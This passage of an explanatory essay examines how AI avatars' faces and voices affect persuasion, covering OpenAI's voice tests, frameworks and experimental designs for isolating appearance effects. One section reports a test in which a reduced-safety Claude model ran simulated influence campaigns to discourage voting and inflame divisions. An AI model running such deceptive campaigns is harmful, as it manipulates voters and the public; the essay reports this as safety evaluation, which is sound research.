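| AI audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| AI conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |

The AI clips had 78% of the human clips' immediate effect, and the AI conversations had 65% of the human conversations' effect. Neither exceeded the human level, so OpenAI rated the risk from voice as low under thresholds it had set in advance.

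Chance may account for some of the gap. If OpenAI divided the participants equally among these four groups and a control group, and the outcome was a yes-or-no preference near 50%, the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the human conversations' 3.1-point lead. The margin would be smaller if OpenAI adjusted for participants' earlier preferences.

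At most a fifth of any immediate effect remained after a week. Participants heard arguments for the other side only after completing the follow-up survey, so those arguments can't explain the decline. A company that measures a face's effect right after a conversation might therefore greatly overestimate how much of it remains when the customer makes a decision.

OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from text as just reaching medium, higher than the risk from voice, but its tests do not show whether text persuaded people more. The text test measured opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, and compared AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The voice test measured party preference and compared AI speech with human speech. To compare text with voice, OpenAI would have had to give people the same arguments in both forms and measure the same opinions.

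The figures also do not isolate the effect of GPT-4o's voice, because the human speakers differed from it in what they said as well as how they sounded. GPT-4o may have had weaker arguments, a less persuasive voice, or both.

Some of OpenAI's testers worried that false claims might be more persuasive in audio, especially if the model spoke with emotion. Most of the company's other voice tests could not address that concern. OpenAI converted written test questions into speech, played them to the model and usually graded only the text of its answers, so a calm answer and an impassioned one with the same words would have received the same grade.

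### What text studies say about information

Large academic studies of AI persuasion have also relied on text. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two from 2025. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the British experiments described earlier, found that packing responses with facts mattered more than personalising them or using a larger model. In the other, Lin and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

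These findings suggest that a persuasive AI system does not need a face. They can't show that information matters more than appearance, because appearance never varied. Suppose that the change in a person's opinion is

*b*₀ + *b*₁ × information + *b*₂ × appearance + *b*₃ × information × appearance.

Here *b*₁ is the effect of more information without a face, *b*₂ is the effect of appearance without information, and *b*₃ is the extent to which each changes the effect of the other. In a text-only study, appearance is zero for everybody, so the equation shrinks to

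*b*₀ + *b*₁ × information.

Even if the study estimates *b*₁ precisely, *b*₂ could be zero or larger than *b*₁. Researchers who call information the main driver of persuasion are comparing it with the other factors they varied, such as personalisation and model size.

Even the estimated effect of information might change once the system has a face. With one unit of appearance, that effect becomes *b*₁ + *b*₃. If a lively presenter distracts a bank's customers from the interest rates, *b*₃ is negative, and extra facts persuade them less than they did in text. If a friendly face keeps customers listening, *b*₃ is positive, and extra facts persuade them more.

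A long list of facts may also persuade people who don't weigh each one, because it makes the speaker seem knowledgeable. In the elaboration likelihood model, the amount of information would then work partly as a peripheral cue. Text studies could test this by adding true but irrelevant facts. Until someone does, the finding that information persuades could mean either that people respond to good evidence or that the amount of it impresses them.

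### Comparisons with human persuaders

A test can include a difference in modality even if its designers didn't mean to study one. Suppose a benchmark compares a typed conversation with an AI model to a 30-second video of a human campaigner. The conversation moves opinions by 10 percentage points and the video by 6. The 4-point gap could be due to the AI's extra time, its ability to answer questions or the use of text instead of video, so the result doesn't show that AI persuades people better than humans do.

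Conversation alone added about 3 points in the British experiments, so it could explain most of that four-point gap. The campaigner's face could also have made the video more or less persuasive. A benchmark that gives only the total can't separate these effects, and its result could change if the campaigner made a longer video or joined a live call.

In the 2026 experiments where AI persuaded people more than human experts did, both sides typed, which kept the modality the same but left out the experts' faces and voices. Suppose the AI leads by 3 points in text, and an expert's face and voice would add 4. The expert would then be more persuasive on video than the AI in text, and the AI would need an avatar that added more than 1 point to regain the lead.

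In OpenAI's voice test, by contrast, human speakers had larger effects than GPT-4o. But the test used an older model and a different measure of opinion, so the contrast doesn't show that having a voice helped the humans. An experiment that put the same experts and the same AI model in both text and video conversations would answer the question directly.

### Simulated listeners

Developers can test far more conversations if another AI model plays the listener. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which copies of Claude played the users of a simulated social media platform. A version of the model with reduced safety training ran two influence campaigns there over several simulated weeks. One tried to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other tried to inflame divisions in a country.

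The model scored 29.5 out of 32 on the first campaign and 28.5 on the second. Both scores fell in the range for Anthropic's second tier of manipulation risk, which covers models that can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic had found that its earlier model, Claude Opus 5, was well below the capability needed to run an autonomous campaign. The normally trained models refused to take part.

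Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between strong models. The second tier also depends on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their new beliefs, which a test with simulated users can't establish. The test is still useful as a measure of how well the model could organise a campaign.

For appearance cues, simulated listeners have a more basic problem. If a simulated customer receives only the transcript *x*, its response is some function *f*(*x*). When two avatars say the same words, the measured cue effect is

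*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) = 0,

however differently real customers would react to the two faces. Running a million simulated conversations would only make this zero look more certain.

If the simulated customer were given a picture or video of the avatar, its answer could change, but it might still not match how real people respond. A model may have learned from its training data which faces people call trustworthy, but to predict persuasion, it must also respond to those faces as strongly as people do when they have money at stake. People also disagree about which faces look trustworthy, so one simulated customer could not represent everyone. Developers would need to compare its responses with those of real people in an experiment, and repeat the comparison for new kinds of faces and messages.

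When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial dialogues to extend their data, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it had with human participants. The researchers think the artificial participants probably behaved differently from the real ones. Simulations can therefore give wrong estimates of a model's propensity to manipulate, as well as its efficacy, even in text-only conversations.

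### Why developers keep to text

Many models output only text. Anthropic states that this is true of Claude, so testing Claude's arguments in text is reasonable. But an Anthropic customer could connect Claude to a speech generator and then to an avatar like AVTR-1, which animates a face from any audio it receives. Anthropic might then test the arguments and the avatar's maker might test the animation, without either testing the combined system.

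Speed is another reason. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company now improves its models more often and needs automated tests to keep up. A computer can grade thousands of transcripts overnight. Recruiting thousands of people takes longer, and comparing twenty faces would require many more participants.

Researchers also can't ethically cause serious harm to test whether a model can, so Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented products as safe substitutes. The same ethical limit applies to experiments with avatars, but it doesn't prevent them. A study could keep the advice about an invented fund the same and randomly assign the face that presents it, as easily as DeepMind assigned chats and cards.

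Some people doubt that pre-release tests of persuasion are useful at all. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) said persuasion is harder to evaluate before release than other serious risks, and more ambiguous than helping someone build a chemical weapon. The researcher thought it reasonable for OpenAI to address malicious persuasion through its terms of service.

That argument is strongest for propaganda campaigns, because their effect depends on who runs them and how many people they reach. It is weaker for the effect of a face, because a randomised experiment can measure that before release. A developer could use the result to judge whether the choice of avatar needs safeguards.

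### OpenAI's changing treatment of persuasion

OpenAI gave GPT-4o a persuasion rating because persuasion was one of four risks it tracked under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. The framework set levels of risk from low to critical, and the company would not release a model that remained above medium.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework for tracking AI risks. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

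The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI left persuasion out of even its research categories, which it uses for risks that don't yet meet its criteria. Persuasion would fit naturally there, since it may not be immediate or irreversible. Opinions usually change gradually and can change back. But OpenAI had already measured persuasion in thousands of people, so difficulty of measurement is a weaker reason to leave it out.

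The change affected how OpenAI tests voice models. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the voice models that OpenAI made the default in July 2026. Testers looked for scams, manipulation and other problems, and OpenAI checked whether the models' responses contained disallowed content or encouraged emotional reliance. OpenAI also rated the models against the three tracked risks. The card reports no experiment on whether the voices change listeners' opinions, although OpenAI had run one for GPT-4o two years earlier.

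Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists it as one of four areas where severe risk may be most likely to arise. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, leading to severe additional harm. Google calls this level exploratory and considers relatively light security sufficient because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

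Google's definition is not limited to text, so a very persuasive avatar could qualify. A face that made the same arguments slightly more persuasive probably would not, because the definition requires a substantial change. That threshold makes sense for a framework about catastrophes, but a company could comply fully without ever measuring how a face affects ordinary purchases.

### European rules on manipulation

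The European Union regulates manipulation in two ways. Article 5 of its AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, whoever carries them out. A voluntary code of practice helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models meet their separate duties under the Act.

Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 prohibits "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban on subliminal techniques would be hard to apply to the bank's avatar, because customers can see its face. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might apply if the bank gave confused elderly customers an avatar that resembled a grandchild and persuaded them to lock away money they needed.

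Persuasion has returned to OpenAI's official documents because of the code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces serious risks under the code and a Californian law. It covers harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. OpenAI defines three risk tiers for each of these except manipulation, for which it has no tiers and describes its approach as exploratory.

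OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing them beforehand. Monitoring can reveal a network of fake accounts that use OpenAI's models to write posts. It would reveal much less about a bank that sends ordinary questions to an OpenAI model and uses another company's software to present the answers with a face, because OpenAI would see only normal advice about savings.

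The framework also focuses on large disasters. Its definition of severe harm includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and its examples of manipulation are influence operations and election interference. If an avatar's face led 10 million savers to lose $100 each, they would lose $1 billion in total, but through 10 million separate decisions. Consumer regulators may be better able to handle such losses than the people who assess AI models for catastrophic risk.

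A regulator would still have to show that the face caused the losses. Customers who deal with an avatar might lose money because of its advice, the account terms or their own circumstances. Neither a transcript nor a comparison of chat with information cards can separate these causes from the effect of the face.

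## How to separate the effect of appearance from the effect of words

A regulator could measure how much a presenter's face affects customers' decisions with an experiment that varies her face and her words independently. Suppose the bank uses the trait models described earlier to edit one realistic face into two versions, one that looks trustworthy and one that looks untrustworthy. Both versions give a one-minute talk about the locked account in the same synthetic voice.

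### Two faces and three talks

The bank writes strong, weak and empty versions of the talk. In the strong version, the presenter says that the account pays a percentage point more than the bank's other accounts and that the state guarantees the deposit. In the weak version, she praises the account's new name and the design of its statements. In the empty version, she mentions the account by name but spends the minute on the bank's opening hours, so customers see her face for just as long without hearing an argument for the account.

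The bank randomly assigns each customer to one of the six combinations of face and talk, or to a control group that gets no message. Everyone then rates the account from 0 to 100. Let *Y*(*f*, *m*) be the average rating among customers who see face *f* and hear talk *m*, and let *Y*₀ be the control group's average. If *H* is the trustworthy-looking face and *L* the untrustworthy-looking one, the cue effect for talk *m* is

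CE(*m*) = [*Y*(*H*, *m*) − *Y*₀] − [*Y*(*L*, *m*) − *Y*₀] = *Y*(*H*, *m*) − *Y*(*L*, *m*).

The control group cancels out of this formula, but it is still needed to tell whether either presenter was persuasive. If the control group averages 50 and viewers of the two presenters average 49 and 45, the cue effect is 4 points even though both presenters lowered the average.

These invented figures show how the cue effect could differ between talks, depending on how the face works:

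| How the face works | Strong talk | Weak talk | Empty talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the account seem better whatever she says | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes people listen more carefully | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Distracts people from the arguments | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Helps only when good arguments are missing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The face-by-argument interaction is CE(strong) − CE(weak), which is 0, 4, −4 and −2 in the four rows. If the bank tested only the strong talk, it could not distinguish the first two rows, because the result is 2 points in both. The difference matters to customers because a face that makes them listen carefully helps them turn down a bad account, while a face that persuades them whatever the presenter says makes them more likely to accept any account, good or bad.

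### Adding text, sound and movement

These six groups all watch a video with sound. To learn which parts of the presentation matter, the bank can add six more groups that get the strong talk in other forms. One group reads it as captions that appear at speaking pace, and another only hears it. Two groups hear it while looking at a still picture of one of the faces, and two watch a muted video of one of the faces with captions.

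| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Audio vs captions | Hearing the words instead of reading them |
| Still face with audio vs audio alone | Adding a picture of that face |
| Video vs still face with audio | Adding movement |
| Muted video with captions vs captions alone | Adding a moving face without a voice |
| Cue effect in video vs cue effect with still pictures | Whether the choice of face matters more when it moves |

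A face and a voice may also reinforce each other. To test this, the bank can calculate

(video − audio) − (muted video − captions).

A positive result would mean the moving face adds more when people can hear it speak. But viewers of the muted video have to divide their attention between the face and the captions, which alone could produce a positive result.

An audio-only group is easy to leave out. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn did not include one, so they could not tell how much of their avatars' advantage over the text chatbot came from speech.

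### How many people the experiment needs

The bank should plan for a small effect, since political videos persuaded people only slightly more than their transcripts did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites another large study, in which adding high-quality listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive. Suppose the bank wants to detect a cue effect of 2 points on its 100-point scale, and customers' ratings have a standard deviation of 25. That standard deviation is realistic, since *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (Nakamura, Breuer and colleagues, 2026) reports one of 21.7 for ratings of political candidates on a similar scale.

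If *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* the effect to detect, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*² = 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450.

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points (80% power).

The bank needs far fewer people if it also asks them about the account before the talk. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at *r* = 0.8, adjusting for the earlier one leaves 1 − *r*², or 36%, of the variance. The standard deviation falls from 25 to 15, so each group needs only about 880 people, and the total for all 13 groups falls from about 31,900 to about 11,400. A question asked just before the talk may reveal the experiment's purpose, so it is better to ask it a week or two earlier, among questions on other subjects.

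The estimate of the interaction compares four groups instead of two, so its variance is twice as large. Detecting an interaction of 2 points would take about 1,760 people per group, even with the earlier ratings. In a complete reversal, the face adds 2 points to the strong talk and takes 2 from the weak one. That is an interaction of 4 points, and detecting it would take about 440 people per group.

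### Why more people cannot make up for too few faces

An experiment that edits a single face can show whether the edit worked on that face, but the bank or a regulator may want to know whether trustworthy-looking presenters are more persuasive in general. Suppose the bank finds photographs of four trustworthy-looking people and four untrustworthy-looking ones, and shows each customer a presenter made from one of the photographs.

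Some people are more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy they look. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, four faces per group leave a standard error of

√(1²/4 + 1²/4) = 0.71 points.

Adding customers doesn't reduce this error. The following table assumes that the two kinds of face are equally persuasive on average, and that the bank adjusts for earlier ratings. The last column shows how often the bank would wrongly announce a difference if its analysis ignored the variation between faces:

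| Customers per group | Standard error from customers | Standard error from faces | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 85% |

With 100,000 customers per group, the bank would measure the difference between these particular faces precisely and mistake it for a difference between types of face. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that the false positive rate can approach 100% as researchers add participants.

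Taking the faces into account removes the false positives but doesn't restore the lost power. With four faces per group, the bank's chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points could not exceed about 65%, however many customers took part. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that power generally levels off in this way when the number of stimuli is fixed. It cites a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

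### A model with random faces and messages

The standard solution comes from *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012), which proposes mixed models that account for variation between participants and between stimuli at the same time. For the bank, it helps to edit every face in both directions, so that each person appears in a trustworthy-looking and an untrustworthy-looking version. It should also write several talks about different accounts and pair every talk with every face. For talks of one strength, the model is then

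rating = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x* + *F* + *Gx* + *M* + *Nx* + *e*,

where *x* is ½ for the trustworthy-looking version and −½ for the other. The average cue effect is *β*₁. *F* is how persuasive a particular person's face is in either version, and *G* is how far the edit's effect on that face departs from the average. *M* and *N* do the same for a particular talk. Each customer watches one video, so *e* contains both the customer's own leanings and noise.

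*F*, *G*, *M* and *N* are *random effects*. The model treats the bank's faces and talks as samples from a larger set that it might have used, and estimates how widely that set varies. With *K* faces and *J* talks, the standard error of the cue effect is roughly

√(2*σ*²/*n* + var(*G*)/*K* + var(*N*)/*J*),

where *n* is the number of customers who see each version.

*F* drops out because every face appears in both versions, so a naturally persuasive face helps both equally. For this reason, Judd and colleagues advise researchers to use the same stimuli in every condition whenever possible. Suppose the bank edits all eight of its faces both ways, and the edit's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across faces. The error from faces then falls from 0.71 to 0.5/√8, or 0.18 points. Each customer still sees only one version, so customers can't guess the purpose by comparing the two.

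The calculation can't make up for a narrow choice of faces. If all eight belong to young women, the result may not apply to older men.

### The case for looking at each face

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers can use five to ten carefully chosen stimuli instead of a large number, provided that they plot the result for each one. On this view, they should worry less about whether other stimuli would have the same average effect and more about whether the chosen ones have their effect for the reason they suppose.

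In Simonsohn's best example, 105 students picked partners for a task from photographs. On average, an expansive "power pose" barely changed how often they picked Black partners (23% against 22%), and the original researchers concluded that poses didn't matter for these partners. But the pose had a significant effect in about half of the photographs, in one direction or the other. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and only 13% in an expansive one.

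A plot can also show that a stimulus works for the wrong reason. In another experiment that Simonsohn reanalysed, people judged whether it was acceptable to reveal a secret. The largest effect of intention came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to get the man help, which has little to do with punishing intentional wrongdoing. In the bank's experiment, the face with the largest effect might be the one on which the edit produced the broadest smile.

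*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) adds a procedure called Mix-and-Match for choosing stimuli systematically, because most researchers choose them in ways nobody could reproduce. For faces, this could mean grouping the candidates by age, sex and ethnicity and drawing some at random from each group.

The bank can plot every face and still fit the mixed model. The disagreement about numbers also matters less when each face appears in both versions, because the error with ten faces is then only about 0.16 points in the example above. An explanation someone thinks of after seeing the plot still needs a new experiment, since it is easy to find one for whichever face ranks highest.

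### Changing only one feature of a speaker

The design assumes that the two presenters differ only in their faces. Deepfake software can help by giving different people the same movements. In one experiment, 159 Swiss and Indian volunteers each supplied a selfie, and researchers copied movements from recordings of another person onto it. In one video, the volunteer looked at the viewer, smiled and nodded while listening to a job interview question. In the other, the same volunteer looked away without smiling or nodding.

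The 823 people who watched one video of each kind rated the expressive volunteers higher on competence (3.54 against 2.80) and warmth (3.56 against 2.82). Since every volunteer made the same movements, differences in how much men and women usually smile could not explain the result. But viewers also found the expressive videos more realistic (3.41 against 3.08), which may have raised the other ratings. The researchers changed gaze, smiling and nodding together, so the experiment can't show which of these affected the ratings. It measured impressions of people who didn't speak, not persuasion.

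The bank can use the same method to give both its presenters identical movements, but people may still perceive those movements differently. In *Reality Check*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same gestures to seven avatars, ranging from a stick figure to a detailed reconstruction of a real man, and had 180 people rate them. Participants rated recorded human gestures as more human-like than AI-generated ones by 2.65 standard deviations on the reconstructed man, but by only 0.88 on the stick figure. When 164 other people compared silent clips, the difference was again easier to see on the reconstructed man. With AI-generated gestures, participants also found him harder to understand than some of the simpler figures.

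The bank's two faces are equally detailed, so any such bias should be much smaller. The bank could check this by asking separate raters how natural each presenter's movements look.

Faces can affect judgments of the rest of the body too. In another of Du and colleagues' experiments, 131 people thought gestures matched the speech better when the avatar moved its lips and blinked than when its face was frozen. A frozen face on a moving body also seemed less human than a blurred one. The bank should therefore freeze the whole picture for its still-face groups. If it wanted to study gestures alone, it could blur the face, which distracted people less than covering it with a mask.

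Researchers can control voices in similar detail. Damann, Knox and Lucas used professional voice actors and editing software to make nearly 1,000 recordings that varied specific features of vocal delivery. They also compared moments in real campaign speeches when candidates repeated a catchphrase almost word for word.

Researchers can also use computer-generated speakers to vary gender and ethnicity while keeping the script the same. In a virtual-reality experiment scheduled to run until the end of December 2026, four avatars (a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman) each tell one of four stories, with the pairing randomised for every participant. The researchers plan to recruit 1,200 people and measure how long they look at each avatar's face, what they remember, and how much of $5 they entrust to each avatar. The design separates the speaker from the story well, although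 there seems to be only one avatar of each type.

### Using videos that already exist

Researchers sometimes study videos they can't edit, such as old campaign advertisements. Showing people randomly chosen videos doesn't randomise the features within them, so it doesn't by itself isolate the effect of any one feature. For example, campaigns may put the candidate on screen mostly in positive scenes, and viewers may be reacting to those scenes rather than to seeing the candidate.

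Nakamura and colleagues try to correct for this by having a generative AI model reconstruct each video. They use the model's internal numbers, which summarise what is on screen, to adjust for differences between moments with and without the candidate. They tested the method on 10,000 levels of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, played by an AI agent. Princess Peach tended to appear alongside pipes, which the agent had to jump over, but her appearance had no effect on the game. A simple analysis wrongly attributed extra jumps to her, while the new method correctly found no effect.

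They then applied the method to 849 advertisements from the 2020 presidential election, which 1,108 people rated continuously with a slider. Making the candidate more likely to appear raised the ratings. This result depends on the assumption that the summary captures everything else that affects the ratings, and an advertisement contains many more influences than a video game. A bank that can edit its presenter's face doesn't need to make this assumption. The result also concerns whether the candidate appears, not what the candidate looks like.

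### When a face changes the conversation

In a live conversation, a face can also influence people by changing what they say. Customers might tell a trustworthy-looking avatar more about their savings, which would let the AI model behind it give more relevant reasons to open the account. In the future-self experiment, Albrecht and colleagues used Claude 4 for every version, but the text, voice and avatar groups discussed different topics.

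Let *W*ₕ be the words that result when customers talk to the trustworthy-looking avatar, and *W*ₗ the words that result with the other one. The *total effect* of the face is

*Y*(*H*, *W*ₕ) − *Y*(*L*, *W*ₗ).

The *direct effect* is what remains when the words *w* are the same:

*Y*(*H*, *w*) − *Y*(*L*, *w*).

A scripted talk measures the direct effect for that script, but customers can't ask questions. To use more natural words, the bank could record live conversations with both avatars, put either face on the avatar's side of each recording, and play the results to new customers. The average ratings might look like this:

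| | Words from conversations with the trustworthy-looking avatar | Words from conversations with the untrustworthy-looking avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy-looking face | 58 | 55 |
| Untrustworthy-looking face | 57 | 54 |

The total effect is 58 − 54 = 4 points. The face adds 1 point directly, whichever words it goes with, and the change in the words adds 3.

The weakness of replayed conversations is that people hear answers to somebody else's questions. A customer who worries about needing the money early may hear a discussion of tax instead. Since conversation usually persuades people more than a fixed message, replays may also underestimate the effects of both appearance and words.

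To measure the total effect on people who take part in the conversation themselves, the bank has to keep the conversation live and hide the avatar's appearance from the model, which could otherwise adapt its arguments to suit the face. The software in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* allows this because it adds an avatar to a commercial voice assistant without changing the assistant's interface, voice or way of generating replies. If the assistant's replies then differ systematically between faces, the users must have caused the difference by talking to it differently.

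Comparing only live conversations that went the same way can bias the estimate of the direct effect. Suppose the trustworthy-looking avatar makes most customers forget to ask about the lock-in. Those who still ask will be unusually sceptical, so comparing them with the ordinary customers who asked the other avatar would make the trustworthy-looking face seem less persuasive than it is.

The total effect is usually more useful to a regulator worried about harm to customers, because it includes every effect of the choice of face. The direct effect measures how much of that harm the regulator would miss by checking only the transcripts.

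### What a face is worth

An effect of 2 points on a rating scale is hard to compare with anything customers care about. A *compensating difference* expresses it in those terms, as the change in a message's or candidate's substance needed to cancel the effect of an appearance cue. In a linear model, it is

compensating difference = cue effect / effect of one unit of substance.

If the trustworthy-looking presenter adds 2 points to the account's rating, and each extra 0.1 percentage points of interest adds 1 point, the other presenter has to offer 0.2 percentage points more interest to get the same rating. On savings of €10,000, that is €20 a year.

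Cinar and Kıbrıs (2023), in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, measured a compensating difference for voices. They recorded three women and three men promising to spend a certain amount per person each year on health or education. They used software to make a higher-pitched and a lower-pitched version of each recording, about 40 hertz apart, which sounded like two different people. In each of 18 votes, 185 students in Turkey chose between the two versions of one speaker. Each student heard either only women or only men.

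When both versions promised 10,000 Turkish lira (about $1,450), 64.5% of the votes went to the lower voice. The researchers then reduced that candidate's promise in steps of 200 lira. The vote came close to 50% at a disadvantage of 200 lira (about $29) for male candidates and 1,000 lira (about $145) for female candidates.

When the promises were equal, the lower voice won 69% of the vote among male candidates and 60% among female candidates. But the compensating difference was five times as large for women, because students responded less to women's spending promises. A large compensating difference can therefore mean either that a cue is powerful or that people pay little attention to the substance. If the bank's customers ignored interest rates completely, even a tiny effect of the face would have an infinite compensating difference.

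The exact amounts are uncertain. Cinar and Kıbrıs treated the voice's advantage as cancelled once the vote was no longer significantly different from 50%. With only about 90 students for each gender of candidate, a true vote share of 55% could easily meet that criterion, so the real compensating differences may be larger. They also didn't preregister the experiment.

A vote near 50% may not mean that voice and policy were in balance, either. Almost all the students wanted more spending on health and education, so someone who cared only about policy would always have chosen the larger promise. Some students may have stopped listening to the numbers and chosen at random. The largest difference tested was 1,000 lira, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a larger one would have reduced the lower voice's share of the vote to below half for female candidates.

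The bank could avoid some of these problems by randomly varying the interest rate as well as the face, over a wide enough range that customers clearly favor the better rate at the extremes. It could then use all the data to estimate the compensating difference in rate, with a confidence interval. Doing the same for voices would put both effects on a common scale, which Klofstad's comparison of faces and voices lacked. The bank could then report, say, that its chosen face was worth €20 per customer per year to it and its chosen voice €5.

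## How to test a system that can choose its own appearance

A company that can generate faces freely can try dozens, keep the one that leads the most people to open accounts, and repeat the search for each kind of customer. The test designs below are mostly proposals. Some have close precedents, but no published test seems to have let an AI system freely choose its face and then measured how that choice affected people.

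### Why the average avatar is the wrong target

An evaluator who shows each customer a randomly chosen avatar measures the avatars' average effect, but the bank's customers will see only the avatar that did best in the bank's own tests.

If the avatars' true effects follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few dozen avatars, which even a small company could generate in an afternoon.

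Political campaigns already use experiments to find their most persuasive advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which would do best. Experiments helped campaigns find the better ones, but mainly benefited campaigns with enough money to show them widely. If it is equally hard to predict which faces will persuade people, a bank with millions of customers would gain the most from testing them.

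### The apparent winner is partly lucky

Suppose the bank tests twenty avatars on 200 customers each. Customers rate the account from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 25. The avatars' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each avatar's average rating then has a standard error of 25/√200, or 1.77 points, so the measured averages vary more than the true effects do. Their standard deviation is

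√(1² + 1.77²) = 2.03 points.

The avatar with the highest measured average will look about 1.87 × 2.03, or 3.8 points, better than the average avatar. But only 1²/2.03², or 24%, of the variance between the measured averages comes from true differences between avatars. The chosen avatar's expected true advantage is therefore 0.24 × 3.8, or about 0.9 points, and it has roughly a one in six chance of being worse than the average avatar. If the bank knew every avatar's true effect, it could gain 1.9 points by choosing the best one.

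Testing each avatar on more people brings the apparent and true advantages together:

| Customers per avatar | Winner's apparent advantage | Winner's expected true advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Adding avatars without adding customers can make the search worse. If the bank spread the same 4,000 customers over 100 avatars, the winning avatar would look about 10 points better than average but would actually be only 0.6 points better.

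This exaggeration is called the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes it from *regret*, the loss from failing to choose the best option. In the example, the bank overestimates its chosen avatar by 2.9 points (3.8 − 0.9). Its regret from missing the best avatar is about 1 point (1.9 − 0.9).

The simplest way to avoid the overestimate is to choose the avatar with one group of customers and measure its effect with another. The bank would randomly assign new customers to see either the winner or an avatar picked at random from the twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.9 points, it would need about 11,600 people in each of these two groups, or about 4,200 in each if it also adjusted for ratings collected beforehand.

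Cross-fitting uses the same people more efficiently. The bank splits its customers in half, chooses a winner with each half, measures it on the other half, and averages the two results. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that this worked best for removing bias when the options were about equally good, as the avatars are here. The halves may choose different avatars, so the average estimates the value of the search rather than of one avatar. This is useful to a regulator if the bank plans to keep searching. If the bank has already finished its test and has no new customers to spare, it could instead adjust the winner's confidence interval for the selection, using the method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024).

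A bank that only wants the best avatar should use all its customer data to choose one, because setting some aside makes a poor choice more likely. It therefore has little commercial reason to produce the unbiased estimate of the avatar's effect that a regulator needs.

### Faces fitted to each customer

Searching for one best face may miss most of what an operator could gain, because people disagree so much about which faces look trustworthy. A bank could instead use the individual face models described earlier to fit a face to each customer.

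A face's effect on a particular customer depends on how well the face works on customers in general and how well it matches that customer. To separate the two, the bank can pair customers at random, then show some of them the face fitted to their partner and the rest the face fitted to them. Every fitted face then appears both with its own customer and with someone else, so any difference between these groups must come from the match. Another group sees one face fitted to the average customer.

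A hypothetical example shows why the bank needs all three groups. Suppose customers rate the account at 57 after seeing the face fitted to them, 53 after seeing the one fitted to their partner, and 55 after seeing the average face. Matching the face to the customer adds 4 points, but the bank gains only 2 by replacing its average face with fitted ones. Without the group that sees a partner's face, an evaluator couldn't tell whether those 2 points came from the match or from a trait all fitted faces share, such as being more distinctive. Everyone has to complete the fitting task, including people who will see the average face, because customers willing to sort 300 faces may be unusual.

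The same comparison works for other kinds of personalised avatar:

| Kind of avatar | Made for this customer | Made for another customer | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted face | Based on the customer's own judgments | Based on the partner's judgments | Based on average judgments |
| Blended face | Contains some of the customer's features | Contains some of the partner's features | Contains features of an average face |
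| Adaptive avatar | Reacts to the customer's expressions | Replays its reactions to the partner | Follows a fixed sequence |

People paired for a blended-face test should match in age group, sex and ethnicity. Otherwise the test would mix the effect of seeing one's own features with the effect of seeing someone from one's own group.

### Avatars that react to the customer

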